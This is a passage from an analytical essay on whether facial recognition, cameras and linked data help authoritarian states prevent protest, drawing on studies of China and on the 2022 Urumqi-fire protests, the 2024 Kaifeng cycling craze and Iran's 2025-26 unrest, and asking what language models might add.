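The weather also predicted unrest mainly on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The study is therefore better evidence on whether facial recognition stops protests from spreading to another city than on whether the police can prevent the first one.

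Police departments that bought facial recognition technology hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues infer that the technology replaced officers on patrol but required staff to examine its output. Better linking of data thus seems to have given analysts more material to review.

Cameras have a clearer record against ordinary crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell more between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crimes committed in public view. To test whether cameras caused the drop, they used the fact that cities with local camera manufacturers installed more cameras. This works only if the manufacturers did not reduce crime in some other way, such as by providing jobs. The finding may not extend to protest, because demonstrators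 want to be seen and so have less reason than thieves to avoid cameras.

### Protests in full view

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that pandemic barriers had trapped the victims. Within three days people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on many university campuses. Some of the crowd in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign.

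The integration gap can hardly explain why the authorities failed to prevent the protests. China's data sharing was at its peak under the health code, when people scanned their phones to enter shops and trains. People had also complained openly about lockdowns all year. But nobody could have learned from a file that this fire, after so many other incidents, would bring strangers out together. Kuran's theory predicts this kind of surprise.

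The state was much better at finding people afterwards. Police used phone location data to trace people who had been near the protests, then called them or visited their homes, and detained some. Officers filled the streets where crowds had gathered, and the demonstrations faded within days. On 7 December the government dropped most of its pandemic controls. It kept power and identified many of its critics, but gave up a policy that Xi had defended for almost three years. The protests were only one reason, since the virus was already spreading despite the controls.

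These protests also differed from the mostly local ones that Beraja and colleagues studied. Even if facial recognition cuts the spread of unrest by a quarter, many people will still protest over a grievance that people in every city share.

The students who cycled from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng in 2024 are a useful case because they were not protesting and had no plan to hide. The craze began in June, when a few students made the trip to eat soup dumplings, and officials in Kaifeng and the state media encouraged it as good for tourism. On the night of 8 November, more than 100,000 riders may have been on the road. Officials then acted quickly across several organisations. Police closed the cycle lanes, universities kept students on campus, and bicycle-hire companies locked bikes that left Zhengzhou.

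The officials detected the rides, integrated their information and were able to act, but they had difficulty deciding what the rides meant. For weeks they saw a harmless trend, then a large crowd of young people that might turn into something else. They may have been right both times. A language model could have processed every post the students wrote and found very little politics in them, but it could not have determined whether a crowd of that size was a risk worth taking. That depended on what 100,000 people would do if something went wrong on the highway, which even the students did not know.

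Tehran shopkeepers began protesting at the end of December 2025, after the currency collapsed, and the protests spread across Iran within days. Once millions were on the streets, the government's cameras and files made little difference, because there were far too many people to arrest and it could not restore the currency's value. On 8 January the government cut off the internet, and its forces killed thousands of people.

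The shutdown was meant to stop protesters from organising and the outside world from watching. It must also have deprived the security services of much of what they normally learned from phones and social media. A government that expected to control the crisis through surveillance would have had reason to leave the network on. Iran's rulers relied instead on men who were willing to shoot, which East Germany's leaders were not sure they had in October 1989.

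Linked records may have helped the authorities more in the weeks that followed, when they were looking for particular people to arrest. The Iranian case is also poor evidence that surveillance failed altogether, because nobody knows how many smaller protests the same system had stopped before December.

### Protests that never happened

That objection applies to every case of this kind, because protests that go ahead make the news, while those the police prevent usually leave no public trace. Choulis and colleagues similarly say that preventive repression in general is hard to assess because outsiders seldom see it.

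If workers in 200 factories were close to striking and the police headed off 190 of the strikes, newspapers would report the ten that went ahead. They would also report ten strikes if workers in only 12 factories were close to striking and the police headed off two. A reader would count ten failures of surveillance in both cases, although the police were very effective in the first and nearly useless in the second. The protests of November 2022 and January 2026 therefore prove that a state with extensive surveillance can still face mass protest, but they do not show how often surveillance works.

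Comparing places gets round part of this problem. In the weather example, the researchers used what happened in similar conditions elsewhere to infer that facial recognition had prevented two protests in eight. But if knowing that the police can recognise faces frightens everyone in China equally, a comparison between prefectures will not capture that fear and will understate the effect of the technology. The comparison will exaggerate the effect if organisers move their protests to a city with fewer cameras.

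Preventing small protests may also leave a government no safer from a large one. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that reports of local unrest are useful to Beijing because they reveal what local officials conceal. Kos's strike would tell the capital about the unpaid overtime. If the police prevent it by detaining her, the workers are still unpaid and the capital may never find out. Xu found that welfare spending grew more slowly where surveillance improved, so the discontent that welfare used to ease may build up. Surveillance could then lead to fewer protests in most years and a bigger one when something sets it off. This is speculation, and there have been too few nationwide protests since facial recognition became common to test it.

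None of these studies covers language models. Xu's data end in 2017, Ma and colleagues' crime figures in 2019, and the unrest data in 2020. The studies measure the effects of linked registers, cameras and facial recognition, which improved how governments collect and link data. Language models mainly improve how governments read it, so nobody can simply add their effect to the older estimates.

How much language models add probably depends on why facial recognition worked. If it worked because desk officers followed up what it found, and there were too few of them, language models could increase the effect a good deal. If it worked because people stayed at home for fear that a camera would recognise them, the models' faster reading would add little, since that fear doesn't depend on anyone reading anything. The fall in hiring and the shift to desk jobs fit the first explanation somewhat better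 but don't exclude the second.

Xu could measure the Golden Shield's effects because counties adopted it years apart. This will be harder to do for language models in China, because DeepSeek spread through the state within months in 2025 and left few places without it. Researchers could still compare provinces that use it heavily with those that use it little, but the heavy users are likely to be rich provinces such as Zhejiang, which differ from poorer ones in many other ways that affect protest.
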